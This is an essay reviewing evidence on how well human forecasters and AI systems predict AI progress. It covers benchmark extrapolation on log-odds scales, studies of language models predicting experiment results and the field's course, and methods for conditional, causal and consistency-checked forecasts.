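The AI Digest survey is a better test, because its forecasts have resolved. Many of its respondents expected human-level AI within a few years but still badly underestimated AI companies' revenue, so distrust of strange outcomes can't explain that error. Epoch AI read their explanations and found that many had assumed revenue would double or triple in a year. Distrust of strange outcomes may still have lowered their forecasts for AI solving a Millennium problem.

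#### Too little knowledge of AI

Superforecasters are mostly generalists, so their errors about AI could come from not knowing the subject. In 2021, Jacob Steinhardt commissioned forecasts for four benchmarks, including MATH and MMLU, as he describes in *AI forecasting two years in* (2023). The forecasts for the first year were poor and underestimated progress. According to *The AI Risk Spectrum* (2025), experts had underestimated it even more. This comparison relies on Steinhardt's own expectations and his sense of what colleagues thought, since he didn't collect forecasts from them.

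Other evidence on whether expertise helps is mixed. Specialists were less wrong than superforecasters in the 2022 tournament, but AI researchers surveyed in December 2024 didn't expect a famous open problem in mathematics to be solved until about 2054. Sarma and colleagues cite an older study of 95 predictions about human-level AI, in which experts' predictions looked much like everyone else's. Expertise seems to help somewhat with forecasting near-term benchmark scores, but many experts made the same mistake.

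#### Reading scores on a straight scale

Todd gives another reason for his own errors. He hadn't fully appreciated that a rise in a benchmark score from 2% to 4% is as much progress as one from 10% to 20%, and treated it more like one from 10% to 12%. When models improve steadily, their scores tend to follow an S-shaped curve, slow at first, fast in the middle and slow again near the top. The logit, or log-odds, turns this curve into a straight line:

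logit(20%) − logit(10%) = −1.386 − (−2.197) = 0.811

logit(12%) − logit(10%) = −1.992 − (−2.197) = 0.205

On this scale, the rise from 10% to 20% is about four times as large as the rise from 10% to 12%. The rise from 2% to 4% is 0.714, close to the rise from 10% to 20%.

The best FrontierMath score rose from 2% in late 2024 to 40.7% at the end of 2025. Continuing at that pace for eight more months would have brought it to about 67% on the ordinary scale, or 88% on the log-odds scale. The actual score was 94% by September 2026. But a forecaster who measured 2025's progress from o3's 24%, announced only weeks after the 2% figure, would have predicted 52% on the ordinary scale and 54% on the log-odds scale. The right scale helps a lot only when the forecaster also has the right pace.

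Forecasts made on the ordinary percentage scale are too high near the top of a benchmark, because going from 80% to 90% is as large a step in log-odds as going from 10% to 20%. This may partly explain why the median forecast in the AI Digest survey was too high on only one of its five benchmarks, SWE-Bench Verified. Scores on that benchmark were already above 70% while the survey was open.

Todd says he had corrected both mistakes by the end of 2025 and that his forecasts were more accurate afterwards. This suggests that some of the underestimation came from errors forecasters can fix once they get feedback.

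### Sempere's hurdles, three years later

Sempere, a member of the forecasting team Samotsvety, wrote his 2023 list of hurdles with early input from his colleague Misha Yagudin. Some of the hurdles have since become less serious.

| Hurdle in 2023 | Does it still hold in late 2026? |
|---|---|
| Forecasters get no quick feedback on long-range questions | Yes, although yearly surveys now give feedback on one-year forecasts |
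| Habits from short-range questions, such as predicting no change, may mislead | Yes |
| Questions have little connection to decisions | Mostly |
| Concepts such as "human-level AI" are vague | Yes for the largest questions, less so for measures such as the time horizon |
| The most important questions resolve too late to be useful | Yes |
| A forecast can lead people to prevent what it predicts | Yes |
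| Nobody collects enough data | Less so for public data, but company data is still scarce |
| Forecasters may not have thought of the true explanation | Yes |
| Forecasters spend too little time on each question | Less so, because AI forecasters make research cheap and some teams now work on AI full-time |

Sempere illustrates the trouble with predicting no change by imagining a disaster that has a 2% chance of happening each year. In each quiet year, a forecaster who always says 2% gets a Brier score 0.0004 worse than one who always says 0%, which adds up to about 0.02 over a typical run of 49 quiet years. In the year the disaster happens, the 2% forecaster scores 0.04 better. Until then, the 0% forecaster has the better record despite giving the wrong probability. Anyone who chose forecasters by their results during decades of fairly slow technological change may therefore have picked people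 with the wrong habits for AI.

Forecasters with good short-term records can also disagree widely about AI, so the answer depends on which of them you ask. Samotsvety expected AI to change the world much more than the superforecasters in the 2022 tournament did, though both groups had earned their reputations on similar questions.

The second-to-last hurdle in the table is the hardest to remove. Bayes' rule moves probability between explanations the forecaster has considered, so it can't help if the true one is missing. Sempere's example is that people who worried about advanced AI had mostly failed to foresee the rise of language models. The AI Futures Project had a milder version of this problem in 2026, when its model allowed for AI speeding up its own development but assigned a very low probability to a speed-up as large as METR estimated.

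Even so, Sempere thought forecasting compared reasonably well with other ways of thinking about AI's future, such as trusting prominent intellectuals. He warned that people who replaced it with scenario planning might do worse, because scenarios can depend on even more assumptions about the future.

### One shared error or many?

Alexander reports that some experts don't think forecasters have a special problem with AI. A good argument for their view is that the outcomes of AI questions are correlated. Suppose ten forecasts each have an even chance of being too low. The chance that all ten are too low is about one in a thousand if the outcomes are independent, but one in two if the overall pace of AI progress decides them all. Many underestimates from the same year may therefore result from a single mistake about that pace.

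Underestimates in several years are harder to dismiss as luck. If each forecast were equally likely to be too high or too low, five underestimates in a row would happen by chance about 3% of the time. But the years aren't independent, because forecasters who are slow to recognise one lasting acceleration will be too low every year until they do. Sarma and colleagues add that forecasters and AI companies share social networks and incentives, so many people can make the same error.

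The errors have also gone in both directions, as they did in the Metaculus tournament. Open Philanthropy compared that tournament with an earlier Metaculus series, in which top forecasters and AI safety experts answered questions about AI. On the 34 questions that had resolved, their forecasts did not lean towards fast or slow progress. They averaged 1.77 on numerical questions, well above the crowd's 0.70 in the later tournament. More recently, Lifland and Kokotajlo found that progress had been slower than *AI 2027* predicted.

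The experts who see no special problem are probably right that forecasters have made fewer separate mistakes than the number of missed forecasts suggests. But if the main mistake was expecting progress to slow down, the usual methods contributed to it, because forecasters who learn them learn to expect a slowdown.

How well a method works also depends on the kind of question being asked about AI. In *Forecasting alpha is running out*, Nardo (2026) argues that the people with the best records on AI got them by taking trend lines seriously, which worked for capabilities but much less well for politics and culture. In a 2021 essay, *What 2026 Looks Like*, Kokotajlo correctly predicted that chatbots would develop into agents, and his estimate of the size of the largest training run in 2024 was close. He wrongly predicted a surge of AI propaganda and an internet split into separate ideological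 zones. *AI 2027* also predicted that China would centralise its AI laboratories by mid-2026, but DeepSeek, Moonshot and Z.ai still compete with one another.

Nardo expects politics, economics and culture to matter increasingly to how AI turns out. Trend lines can't show whether the United States and China will negotiate over AI, or whether lost jobs will cause a populist backlash. Past arms talks and political reactions to unemployment offer at least some precedents, so the superforecasters' habits may work better on these questions than they have on benchmark scores.

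## Can AI systems forecast AI progress?

Language models can predict some things about AI fairly well, such as whether a change to a program will improve its results or which of two existing systems will score higher on a test. There is much less evidence on whether they can predict the course of the whole field, and most of it is discouraging. Alexander argues that a reliable AI forecaster of AI progress would be useful even though politicians are hard to persuade with forecasts, because many people in AI safety already take forecasts seriously and could quickly use one in their grants and policy work.

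### Predicting the result of one experiment

Researchers who train AI systems have more ideas than they have computing power to test. In *Can LLMs predict the outcomes of machine learning experiments?*, Bansal, Pareja and colleagues (2026) measured how well language models can predict which ideas will work. They took eight old contests from Kaggle, a website where people compete to build the most accurate model of some data, and started each with a middling program. Three language models proposed changes, made them and recorded the new scores. In one case, adding a second model and averaging the two models' predictions cut the error measure from 0.432 to 0.361. The researchers asked for changes that would worsen the score half the time, so that the set would include both helpful and harmful changes. They ended up with 269 usable ideas.

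Five language models then predicted the score after each change, given the task, the existing program and its score, the idea and the new code. To pool the tasks, the researchers divided each change in score by σ, the standard deviation of the score changes on the same task. The last column of the table is calculated from their results.

| Model | R² | Direction right | Predicted change for each 1σ of actual change | Actual change for each 1σ of predicted change |
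|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 5.5 | 0.49 | 82% | 0.61σ | 0.80σ |
| Claude Fable 5.1 | 0.41 | 78% | 0.57σ | 0.72σ |
| GPT-6 Astra | 0.38 | 76% | 0.56σ | 0.68σ |
| GLM-5.3 | 0.18 | 72% | 0.25σ | 0.72σ |
| Kimi K3 | 0.13 | 69% | 0.21σ | 0.62σ |

R² is 0 when predictions have no straight-line relationship with outcomes and 1 when they fit one perfectly. R² also measures how useful the predictions are for choosing which ideas to run. Under simple statistical assumptions, the expected advantage of a model's top-ranked idea over the average idea is √R² times the best idea's advantage. That fraction is 70% for Opus 5.5 and 36% for Kimi K3.

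Bansal and colleagues conclude that all five models underestimate large changes, because every figure in the fourth column is below 1σ. But a good forecaster with incomplete information would do the same, since large changes are often partly due to things nobody could have known beforehand. To find out whether predictions are too timid, one has to start from the prediction and ask what happened on average. For Opus 5.5,

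actual change per unit of predicted change = R² / 0.61 = 0.49 / 0.61 ≈ 0.80

When Opus 5.5 predicted a change of 1σ, the actual change averaged about 0.8σ, so its predictions were slightly too large. The other models overestimated the changes by more. This counts against the idea that language models are too cautious about everything to do with AI.

The test may overstate the models' skill. The contests are public, so the models have probably read about the methods that won them. Real researchers also rarely propose changes they expect to do harm, and have to choose among ideas that all look promising. Accuracy also varied widely by task. Opus 5.5 had an R² of 0.94 on spotting abusive comments and 0.39 on recognising dog breeds.

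Jaffe and Sherburn (2026) kept the tasks in *TasteVal* secret so that models could not have read about them. They asked models to predict the scores of 1,173 experiments, given the earlier experiments in the same series and their scores. Repeating the last score gave an average error of 0.608, where 1 is the usual change from one experiment to the next. Even a perfect forecaster would have an error of at least 0.211, because running the same experiment again gives a slightly different score. Models have closed about half the gap between those two figures, with an error of about 0.41. On the current trend, they would close 90% of it by October 2030. Neither study compares these predictions with people's, so it is unclear whether an experienced researcher would do better.

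#### Choosing experiments

TasteVal's main test includes people, but it measures how well they choose and interpret experiments. Its eight tasks include selecting training data and fine-tuning language models. A person or a model designs each experiment, and the same coding agent always runs it on one chip, with a limit of 40 hours of computing. Jaffe and Sherburn recruited 24 experts, at least two for each task, and used the best attempt on each task as the human standard.

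Opus 5.5 was 2.3 times as efficient with computing as that standard (95% interval 1.15 to 4.37), based on the computing needed to reach the same score. If the best expert took 40 hours to reach a score that the model reached in 20, the model would be twice as efficient. The model's attempts cost an average of $282 each, compared with $9,123 for the experts.

This efficiency has doubled about every three months since December 2025. The models' final scores relative to the experts' have doubled only every 14.6 months, with no sign of acceleration. Models have therefore improved faster in how quickly they reach a good result than in how good their final result is. The experts were still better at telling a real improvement from luck. The strongest experts began by measuring how much the score varied between identical runs, while Fable 5.1 seldom repeated an experiment. When the researchers hid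 the scoring method on four tasks, Opus 5.0's efficiency fell by about half, although with so few tasks this could be chance.

Skill at choosing experiments is weak evidence of skill at forecasting AI progress, because a researcher gets feedback after each experiment and can try again, while a forecaster of the field gets one guess and may wait years for the answer. But that skill is also one cause of AI progress. When Jaffe and Sherburn put their three-month trend into the AI Futures Model, the chance that better research taste alone would lead to runaway acceleration rose from 51% to 88%, and the median date for superintelligence moved from mid-2030 to late 2028. They call these results "naive extrapolations, not forecasts" because their tasks are small and easy to score.

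### Predicting the score of a named system

Contestants at the machine learning conference NeurIPS in 2026 wrote programs to estimate the chance that an AI system would correctly answer each question on an unfamiliar benchmark. The programs could see up to 31 of the system's marked answers, one at a time, but also had to make predictions before seeing any. *How Much Do Language Models Already Know About AI Systems* (Shan, Yang and Zhao, 2026) describes an entry that first gave Claude Opus 5.5 the system's name, a few facts about it and some sample questions, then asked what share the system would get right.

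Their program treats this estimate as if it were worth four marked answers. If the estimate is q, it first moves it towards 50%:

m = 0.5 + 0.75 × (q − 0.5)

After n answers, of which k are right, the prediction is

(k + 4m) / (n + 4)

If the model estimates 90%, m is 80%. If the system then gets only one of its first four questions right, the prediction falls to (1 + 3.2)/8, or about 53%. In trial runs of the contest, starting from the estimate gave a Brier score of 0.199 before the first answer, compared with 0.25 for always predicting 50%.

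Shan and colleagues also tested whether language models could predict which of two systems would score higher. Opus 5.5, GPT-6.2 Sol and Gemini 4 Carbon ordered 77 to 80% of 4,181 pairs correctly, compared with 64% for assuming the newer system was better. Almost all of this skill came from the systems' names. In a separate test, Opus 5.5 ordered 81.7% of pairs correctly when given only the names and sample questions, and 82.0% when given the full description. A simple statistical rule using features such as the version number and words like "mini" ordered 74.4% correctly, so these features do not fully explain the model's accuracy.

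The systems in these tests all predated the models' training cutoffs. The next table shows how much more accurately each model ordered pairs than sorting by release date would, in percentage points, before and after the model's own cutoff. The two older models were tested on different benchmarks from the two newer ones, so figures are comparable only within a row.

| Model | Systems released before its cutoff | Systems released after its cutoff |
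|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | +16 | −7 |
| GPT-4.1 | +14 | +3 |
| Claude Opus 5.5 | +16 | +8 |
| GPT-6.2 Sol | +10 | +7 |

Memory doesn't explain all of the drop, because the simple rule also did worse on newer systems. But Opus 5.5's remaining advantage came from ranking Anthropic's and OpenAI's systems against other developers' systems. Among those two companies' systems, it did no better than ranking by release date. On eight benchmarks released after its cutoff, it beat ranking by release date by only two points, which could easily be chance.

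Ranking known systems is easier than predicting how unreleased ones will perform because people have tested the known systems and written about them. A model trained on many such comparisons can pick which of two systems has the better reputation without working out what either can do. An unreleased system has no reputation, and its abilities depend on decisions its developers may not have made yet. A ranking also doesn't show how high the scores are, so even a perfect ranking of the systems tested on FrontierMath by late 2024 would not have helped predict how far scores would rise over the next two years.

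### Predicting the course of the field

CUSP is the closest thing to a scored record of AI forecasts about AI. Wu, Lu and colleagues (2026) introduced the benchmark in *Scientific reasoning does not reliably translate into scientific forecasting in frontier AI*. They turned 4,760 scientific advances from January 2024 to March 2026, including 1,141 in AI, into questions for six language models. Depending on the question, the models had to predict whether a particular result would appear by a given date, which method would produce it, or in which month it would appear.

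The models correctly answered between 45% and 53% of the yes-or-no questions about advances after their training cutoffs. Always answering "No" would have been right 57% of the time. The models did much better when choosing the method from four options, with GPT-5.4 getting 79% right. Their predicted dates were too late on average, and the median error ranged from four months for Llama 3.3 to 26 months for GPT-4o.

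For 100 of the AI advances, Wu and colleagues gave people and GPT-4o the same background material. People were right on 73% of yes-or-no questions and GPT-4o on 52.5%. People also did better on dates, which the researchers scored as

e^(−0.1 × months of error)

so that an exact answer earns 1 and an answer a year out earns 0.30. People averaged 0.65 and GPT-4o 0.54. The people answered after many of the events had happened, and although the researchers told them to skip anything they recognised, some may have half remembered an answer. GPT-4o was also an old model by then, with a training cutoff in October 2023, so the comparison is a poor guide to current systems.

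The late dates are weaker evidence of poor forecasting than they seem, because CUSP includes only advances that happened by March 2026. If one of ten possible advances will arrive in each of the next ten years, a forecaster who knows this but not the order would date all ten about five years ahead. A benchmark that closes after two years would contain only the first two, and the forecaster would seem three or four years late on both. The yes-or-no questions have a similar problem. Each describes a very specific finding, sometimes altered to make it false, and GPT-5.4 reasonably rejected one real finding about opioids because such exact results are rare. But about 43% of the answers were "Yes", because the questions came from published papers.

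One question about AI avoids this selection because the researchers asked it before anyone knew the answer. In April 2026, when the best score on a version of OSWorld, a benchmark of computer tasks, was 79.6%, they asked models when it would reach 83%. Claude Opus 4.8 scored 83.4% in May, earlier than any model had predicted. The models predicted the timing of AI advances better than the timing of advances in biology, chemistry, physics or medicine.

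The AI forecasters that now match skilled people combine current models with live search and a scaffold. They seem to have no comparable public record on questions about AI. Such a record would need to include many of these questions, answered before the outcomes were known. Until one exists, most claims about how well these systems forecast AI rest on a few examples.

### The 5% forecast

Alexander's main example is a forecast from summer 2026, when top human and AI forecasters gave a 5% chance that AI would solve a Millennium Prize problem that year. OpenAI announced its Navier–Stokes solution on 8 September. The forecast has a Brier score of 0.90, almost as bad as possible. But a single miss is weak evidence of poor forecasting, since a well-calibrated forecaster's 5% events happen one time in 20. If another forecaster had said 30%, the result would be six times as likely under that forecast,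 which is a modest reason to trust that forecaster more.

A simple base rate gives almost the same answer as the forecasters did. Laplace's rule, in the form that allows for past successes, puts the chance of another success in the next attempt at

(s + 1)/(n + 2)

after s successes in n attempts. Between the prize's creation in 2000 and the summer of 2026, one problem fell in 26 years. The chance for the next year is then 2/28, or about 7%, and for half a year about 4%. The rule counts solutions by anyone, so a forecaster who reached 5% for AI alone was already allowing for some progress. It was far too little, because the 26 years say almost nothing about what thousands of AI agents can do.

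Forecasters could not have settled the question from public evidence either. According to Daily Baltic's *AI helps tackle Millennium Prize problems, but prizes remain unclaimed* (2026), OpenAI's solution took about 10,000 agents 88 hours and cost at least $10 million in computing and electricity. A forecaster therefore had to predict whether a company would spend that much on one problem, and a news search a week earlier would probably have found no sign that one would. OpenAI has also said it won't seek the prize, so a question that required an award would still not have resolved "Yes".

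One missed forecast can't refute the experts who think forecasters have no special problem predicting AI progress. AI forecasters also have a much shorter record than human forecasters. They have matched the best humans for less than a year, so nobody can yet show that they make the same mistake every year.

### Why might AI forecasters get AI wrong?

One possible cause is old training data. Knowledge that is six months out of date does little harm in most subjects. But if METR's time horizon doubles every 3.6 months, a six-month-old figure is less than a third of the current one. Search can correct this, but only if the forecaster looks up the figure and doesn't mistake an old one for the latest.

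CUSP suggests that old training data explains only part of the error. GPT-4o and Llama 3.3 have training cutoffs two months apart, yet GPT-4o's predicted dates were late by a median of 26 months and Llama's by four. Giving GPT-5.4 more information from before its cutoff raised its date score by only 0.07, so it also made poor use of what was already known.

A second explanation is that AI forecasters imitate cautious people. Language models learn from human writing, most human forecasts of AI progress have been too low, and AI forecasters with search can also read the latest ones. Training on resolved questions could lower their forecasts further, because most of those questions resolve "No". The shared 5% forecast is consistent with this explanation, but people and AI forecasters could also have reached it separately by reasoning from the same short history.

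Other evidence is hard to reconcile with imitation. Bots were far more confident than the Pro forecasters that a bot would finish in the top 100 of a Metaculus contest. Models also made bold predictions in Bansal and colleagues' study, perhaps because there were no human forecasts of those experiments to copy. Models may therefore be cautious mainly where people have been cautious in print, but nobody seems to have tested this directly.

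Limited base-rate data probably explains more of the Millennium forecast. The instructions and training that make AI forecasters accurate on other questions lead them to favour the history of the event itself. In this case, that history was 26 years of mostly failed attempts by people. Recent AI progress on other hard mathematics was more relevant, but there was no rule for converting a benchmark score into the chance of solving a famous problem.

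Errors of this kind don't always make forecasts too low. In CUSP, the models were overconfident on yes-or-no questions, and two of the six leaned towards "Yes". Raising every AI forecast of AI progress would therefore be a crude correction.

### When is it fair to ignore the forecast?

In July 2026, Alexander tried two commercial AI forecasters, from FutureSearch and Preseen. He asked whether a project to prevent respiratory infections would halve the rate of colds by 2040. FutureSearch's forecast was 7% and Preseen's was 8.8%, while a human superforecaster estimated 5 to 10%. He then asked about a treaty between the United States and China to slow AI down, with cryptographic checks on what data centres are doing. FutureSearch's forecast was 1% and Preseen's was 2.2%.

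Alexander did not welcome this, because his movement had recently put much of its money and energy into getting such a treaty. He decided that AI forecasters had not proved themselves on this kind of question, and pointed out that AI experts had predicted AI better than superforecasters had in the past. He was uneasy about his decision and admitted that he was rejecting the forecasters "the first time they really challenge my worldview".

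His argument is partly right. Researchers have mostly tested AI forecasters on events a few months away, and no country has signed a treaty like this one. The chance of a treaty also depends on AI progress, which forecasters have underestimated. Suppose, purely as an illustration, that a forecaster gives a 20% chance to rapid progress, and thinks a treaty has an 8% chance if progress is rapid and 0.5% if it isn't. The overall chance is

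0.2 × 8% + 0.8 × 0.5% = 2%

If the true chance of rapid progress is 60%, the forecast becomes 0.6 × 8% + 0.4 × 0.5%, or 5%. In this example, the known error is a reason to more than double the forecast, but not to raise it to 30% or 50%, which would require a different view of how governments respond to rapid progress.

The success of AI experts gives less support than Alexander suggests, because their good record, as Nardo argues, is mostly on technical questions. A treaty is mostly a political question, and AI forecasters do have a record on those.

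Alexander's treatment of the cold forecast also shows a double standard. That forecast was for 14 years ahead, also far outside the tested range, but he treated its close agreement with a human superforecaster as a good sign. If the treaty forecasts had come out at 40%, he might well have quoted them. He would have a much better case for setting them aside if he had decided which questions were out of range before seeing the answers and would have ignored a welcome answer for the same reason, or if he had offered another forecast from a source with a better record on treaties. He did none of this, so his decision looks at least partly motivated by the answer he wanted, as he more or less concedes. The two low answers deserve some weight, though less than two independent opinions would, since the companies' systems probably use similar models and draw on the same news.

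The movement could accept a 2% forecast and still campaign, because raising the treaty's chance from 2% to 3% could be worth a great deal if the treaty would prevent a catastrophe. Funders need to know how much their campaign changes that chance, which is a conditional question. Alexander reports that AI forecasters did significantly worse on conditional questions than on ordinary ones when the Forecasting Research Institute tested them about a year earlier.

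## What would a combined research programme need?

The closest thing so far to a combined programme is the Forecasting Research Institute's *Automated AI Risk Outlook (AIRO)* (2026), a website that publishes AI systems' forecasts of catastrophes, including those that AI might cause. According to the site, several leading language models repeat the forecasts every week. Each does its own web research and gives its reasons and main sources. The models also estimate how the risks would change if AI advanced faster or slower than expected.

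Nobody will be able to score most of these forecasts for a long time. The Forecasting Research Institute's *Automating Catastrophic Risk Forecasts* (2026) reports that experts put the chance of an AI-related catastrophe by 2030 at 0.3%. Suppose one model also gives 0.3% and another gives 3%. If no catastrophe happens, their Brier scores will differ by less than 0.001, which is almost no evidence about which model was right. A combined programme would have to test the same forecasters on questions that resolve sooner.

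### Questions about AI

FutureSearch's system already writes and resolves questions automatically, but Bosse and colleagues sorted its 1,499 questions into 12 topics, none of which was AI. The largest topic was regulation and policy, with 337 questions, and 121 questions were about diplomacy over the war in Gaza. The topics depend on the system's source texts, which were mostly news articles. Using model release notes, company accounts and benchmark results as sources should lead to questions about AI, although many would concern the same few models.

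The programme would also need AI systems, generalist forecasters and AI specialists to answer the same questions. LEAP has no AI systems among its forecasters. FutureEval has no team of AI specialists, and most of its questions are about subjects other than AI. Nobody seems to have compared all three kinds of forecaster on one large set of questions about AI.

Such a set would go out of date quickly. The best FrontierMath score rose from 2% to 94% in under two years, so new questions about that benchmark would hardly separate good forecasters from bad ones. If Nardo is right that politics and economics will increasingly determine how AI turns out, the set also needs questions about laws, investment and jobs.

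#### Linking near results to distant ones

Some short-range questions are worth asking because the answers would change people's views about a distant outcome. In 2025, Active Site ran a randomised trial to measure how much language models help people with laboratory work in biology. The Forecasting Research Institute's *How Well Did Superforecasters and Experts Predict Wet Lab Skill Uplift* reports that superforecasters predicted the results more accurately than specialists in biosecurity and virology. After seeing the results, most forecasters slightly lowered their estimates of the chance that people would cause a large disease outbreak in 2028. They also said that if a later trial found that language models made people five times as capable, the chance of such an outbreak would be about twice as high.

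A forecaster who links two questions in this way has committed herself to a particular change of mind. Her forecast now must equal the average of her possible later forecasts, weighted by how likely she thinks each one is:

forecast now = s × (forecast if the trial finds a large effect) + (1 − s) × (forecast if it does not)

where s is the chance of a large effect. Suppose she puts the chance of an outbreak at 2%, would double it to 4% after a large effect, and gives a large effect a 10% chance. Her forecast after any other result has to be (2% − 0.4%)/0.9, or about 1.8%. If the trial finds little and she drops to 1%, then either one of her earlier numbers was wrong or she has learned something else in the meantime. Researchers can check this as soon as the trial reports, without waiting for 2028.

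The same calculation shows which indicators are worth using. In this example, nine times out of ten the trial would move her forecast by only a fifth of a percentage point. Most benchmark scores would probably be even less informative, since the 2022 Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament showed that people's disagreements about AI's effects were not about benchmark progress. A good indicator must be a result that people predict differently when they disagree about the distant outcome.

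### Conditional and causal forecasts

A conditional forecast gives the chance of one event if another happens. A causal forecast gives the chance of the first event if somebody makes the second happen, with everything before it left unchanged. Policymakers usually want the causal forecast. The two can differ even in direction, since an outcome can be more likely when a policy is adopted even though adopting the policy makes the outcome less likely.

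Suppose a government wants to know how a law requiring outside testing of AI models before release would affect the chance of a major AI-assisted cyberattack. Governments are more likely to pass such a law after AI has proved dangerous. In the invented figures below, the law reduces the risk by at least a third whether or not AI has proved dangerous.

| Situation | Chance of the situation | Chance that the law passes | Chance of an attack with the law | Chance of an attack without it |
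|---|---|---|---|---|
| AI has proved dangerous | 40% | 70% | 20% | 30% |
| AI has not proved dangerous | 60% | 20% | 3% | 5% |

The law passes in 40% of cases overall, and in 70% of those AI has proved dangerous. Among the cases without the law, the share is only 20%. The conditional forecasts are therefore

if the law passes: 0.7 × 20% + 0.3 × 3% = 14.9%

if it does not: 0.2 × 30% + 0.8 × 5% = 10%

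and the law appears to make attacks more likely. The causal forecasts use the original 40% and 60% in both lines, because passing a law doesn't change how dangerous AI had already proved to be:

if the government imposes the law: 0.4 × 20% + 0.6 × 3% = 9.8%

if the government blocks it: 0.4 × 30% + 0.6 × 5% = 15%

A minister who read the conditional forecasts as causal would reject a law that prevents about a third of attacks.

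Prediction markets struggle with conditional questions because they have to refund traders when the condition doesn't come true. AI forecasters don't have this problem, but in the Forecasting Research Institute's test they did markedly worse on conditional questions than on ordinary ones, though Alexander gives no figures for the difference. He reports that the models apparently didn't fully understand what a conditional question was. The people he spoke to at the institute expected gradual improvement, not a sudden jump. They thought AI forecasters were still worse than top superforecasters at conditional questions but would not guess how they compared with an average smart person. They expected better measurements within a few months.

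They also suggested building a causal forecast out of conditional ones by adding the possible common causes as further conditions, as the example does with how dangerous AI has proved. Ten yes-or-no causes give 2¹⁰, or 1,024, combinations. An AI forecaster could forecast all of them, though no person would. FutureSearch already offers separate tools for the two kinds of question. In *Forecast Conditional Scenarios*, FutureSearch advises customers to use the causal tool when they control the condition, for example when choosing how much to fund a project.

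Adding conditions has two weaknesses that more computing won't remove. The answer is still distorted if the forecaster leaves out an important common cause. It is also distorted if she includes something the law changes, such as how much companies spend on security after it passes, because holding that fixed hides part of the law's effect. According to Alexander, nobody has studied how well the method works in practice.

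#### Replaying a game of Freeciv

Nobody can run the real world both with and without a law. The Forecasting Research Institute has turned to *Freeciv*, a free version of the strategy game *Civilization*, because researchers can save a game, change one thing and continue from the same point. IARPA, a US intelligence research agency, proposed something similar in 2017 with human forecasters.

Lee, Merrill and Karger published the first version in June 2026, in *ForecastBench-Sim*. A forecaster reads a report on a game at turn 60, with figures for each civilisation's cities, treasury and technologies, and predicts what will happen in later turns. For the causal questions, the researchers edited the saved game, either changing a civilisation's government to a republic or adding 500 gold to its treasury. They described these tests as demonstrations and played each game forward only once.

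In November, Lee, Merrill and colleagues (2026) published a much larger study, also called *ForecastBench-Sim*, with 24 language models. They played eight games to turn 60 and then continued each of them 1,000 times with different random events. If an event happens in 700 of the 1,000 continuations, its true chance q is about 70%, and a forecast f scores

(f − q)²

The squared difference between a forecast and an event's true probability is the expected Brier score minus the part due to the event's own uncertainty. When the true probability is known, a single question is enough to show that a forecast of 60% was too low, whereas showing this with real events would take hundreds of questions.

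For the conditional questions, each model forecast an event, learned one true fact about what happened after turn 60, and forecast the event again. When the fact should have moved the forecast by more than five percentage points, the models moved it in the right direction about 90% of the time. But they moved it by the wrong amount so often that their average score, 0.119, was slightly worse than if they had kept their first forecasts.

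Most of the models' error, however, must have come from not knowing how these games usually go, rather than from misusing the new fact. A forecaster who knew each event's true chance beforehand and then ignored the fact would have scored 0.015. On ordinary *Freeciv* questions with middling probabilities, no model did as well as a simple base rate taken from the other games. When models do badly on a test's ordinary questions, we can't tell from that test whether conditional questions give them special trouble.

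The November study tested causal questions in a disease simulator instead of *Freeciv*. The models read a report on an outbreak in a region of 5,000 simulated people and forecast new infections, with and without a vaccination campaign covering 25%, 50% or 90% of them. All 23 models that answered every question beat a baseline that ignored the vaccine. But on the questions without a vaccine, only seven of 24 models beat standard epidemic equations, which anyone could have applied using the report. Vaccines are also an easy case because their effect follows from known rules, whereas the effect of an AI law depends on how companies, voters and rival governments respond.

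One of the models' errors in these simulations matters for forecasts about AI. Most quantities in *Freeciv* grow strongly after turn 60, and the models underestimated how high they might go. A calibrated forecaster's 75th percentile is too low 25% of the time, but the models' were too low 56% of the time at 150 turns ahead. Lee and colleagues found the same error in forecasts of historical measles outbreaks in the United States. This looks a lot like the underestimates of AI progress, so part of that problem may be a general weakness at forecasting growth, although nobody has tested the connection.

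The models also made the opposite error, overestimating rare events. On *Freeciv* events with a true probability of 5% or less (2% on average), the models' average forecasts ranged from 13% to 34%. Some overestimation is unavoidable when researchers pick questions by their true probability, because forecasters can't know which events are that unlikely. The gap is still large enough to cast doubt on AIRO, where language models forecast very rare events. Lee and colleagues mostly ran the models with as little reasoning as possible and without search, so an AI forecaster with more reasoning and search may do better.

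#### Real trials

Causal forecasts can also be checked against the results of real-world trials. In *Can Artificial Intelligence Forecast Treatment Effects in Economics?* (2026), language models used the plans for 635 evaluations of development programmes to predict the size of each effect. Their forecasts were substantially more accurate than predicting either no effect or the average effect found in other papers. Forecasts tended to be more accurate when the plans were longer.

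Few AI policies are tested in randomised trials, but some effects of AI are, as in Active Site's laboratory study and METR's experiment on programmers. A combined programme could collect every such trial before the results are published and ask all its forecasters to predict them. There would be perhaps dozens of these trials a year, far fewer than in development economics.

### Checking forecasts that nobody can resolve yet

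Forecasts about 2035 can contradict one another today. Let A be the event that AI takes over all of a leading AI company's research by the end of 2032, and B the event that US unemployment exceeds 10% in 2035. Suppose an AI forecaster, answering three separate questions, says

P(A) = 40%

P(B given A) = 50%

P(A and B) = 10%

P(A and B) must equal P(A) × P(B given A), which is 20%. At least one of the three forecasts is wrong, whatever happens.

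Someone who could bet against these forecasts would be certain to win. The table shows how, with amounts in cents and contracts that pay a dollar. The bet on B given A is cancelled if A doesn't happen.

| Bet | A and B both happen | A happens, B does not | A does not happen |
|---|---|---|---|
| Buy "A and B" at 10 cents | +90 | −10 | −10 |
| Sell "B given A" at 50 cents | −50 | +50 | 0 |
| Sell half a contract on A at 40 cents | −30 | −30 | +20 |
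| **Total** | **+10** | **+10** | **+10** |

The sure profit of 10 cents equals the gap between 20% and 10%, so it also measures the size of the contradiction.

The check doesn't show which forecast to change. Raising P(A and B) to 20%, lowering P(B given A) to 25% or lowering P(A) to 20% would remove the contradiction, but each would mean something very different to a government planning for unemployment. Yuan, Alur and colleagues (2026), in *Logically Consistent Accurate Forecasts*, tried to solve this by using the forecaster's reasoning. For each question, a language model wrote related questions, such as ones about the opposite event, a full set of alternatives, or a chain in which each event implies the next. An AI forecaster answered them all separately. The researchers then trained a small model to read each group of forecasts and the reasoning behind them, and revise the forecasts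 together.

Yuan and colleagues' method improved the Brier score on ForecastBench questions from 0.152 to 0.138 (9.3%) and reduced three measures of contradiction by 82 to 90%. Without the written reasoning, the Brier score improved by only 2.7%. They also compared their method with simpler ones.

| Method | Change in Brier score (negative is better) | Change in contradictions among opposites and alternatives |
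|---|---|---|
| Trained model that reads the reasoning | −9.3% | −86% |
| Average of ten runs | −6.6% | −42% |
| Move to the nearest consistent set of forecasts | −2.8% | −100% |
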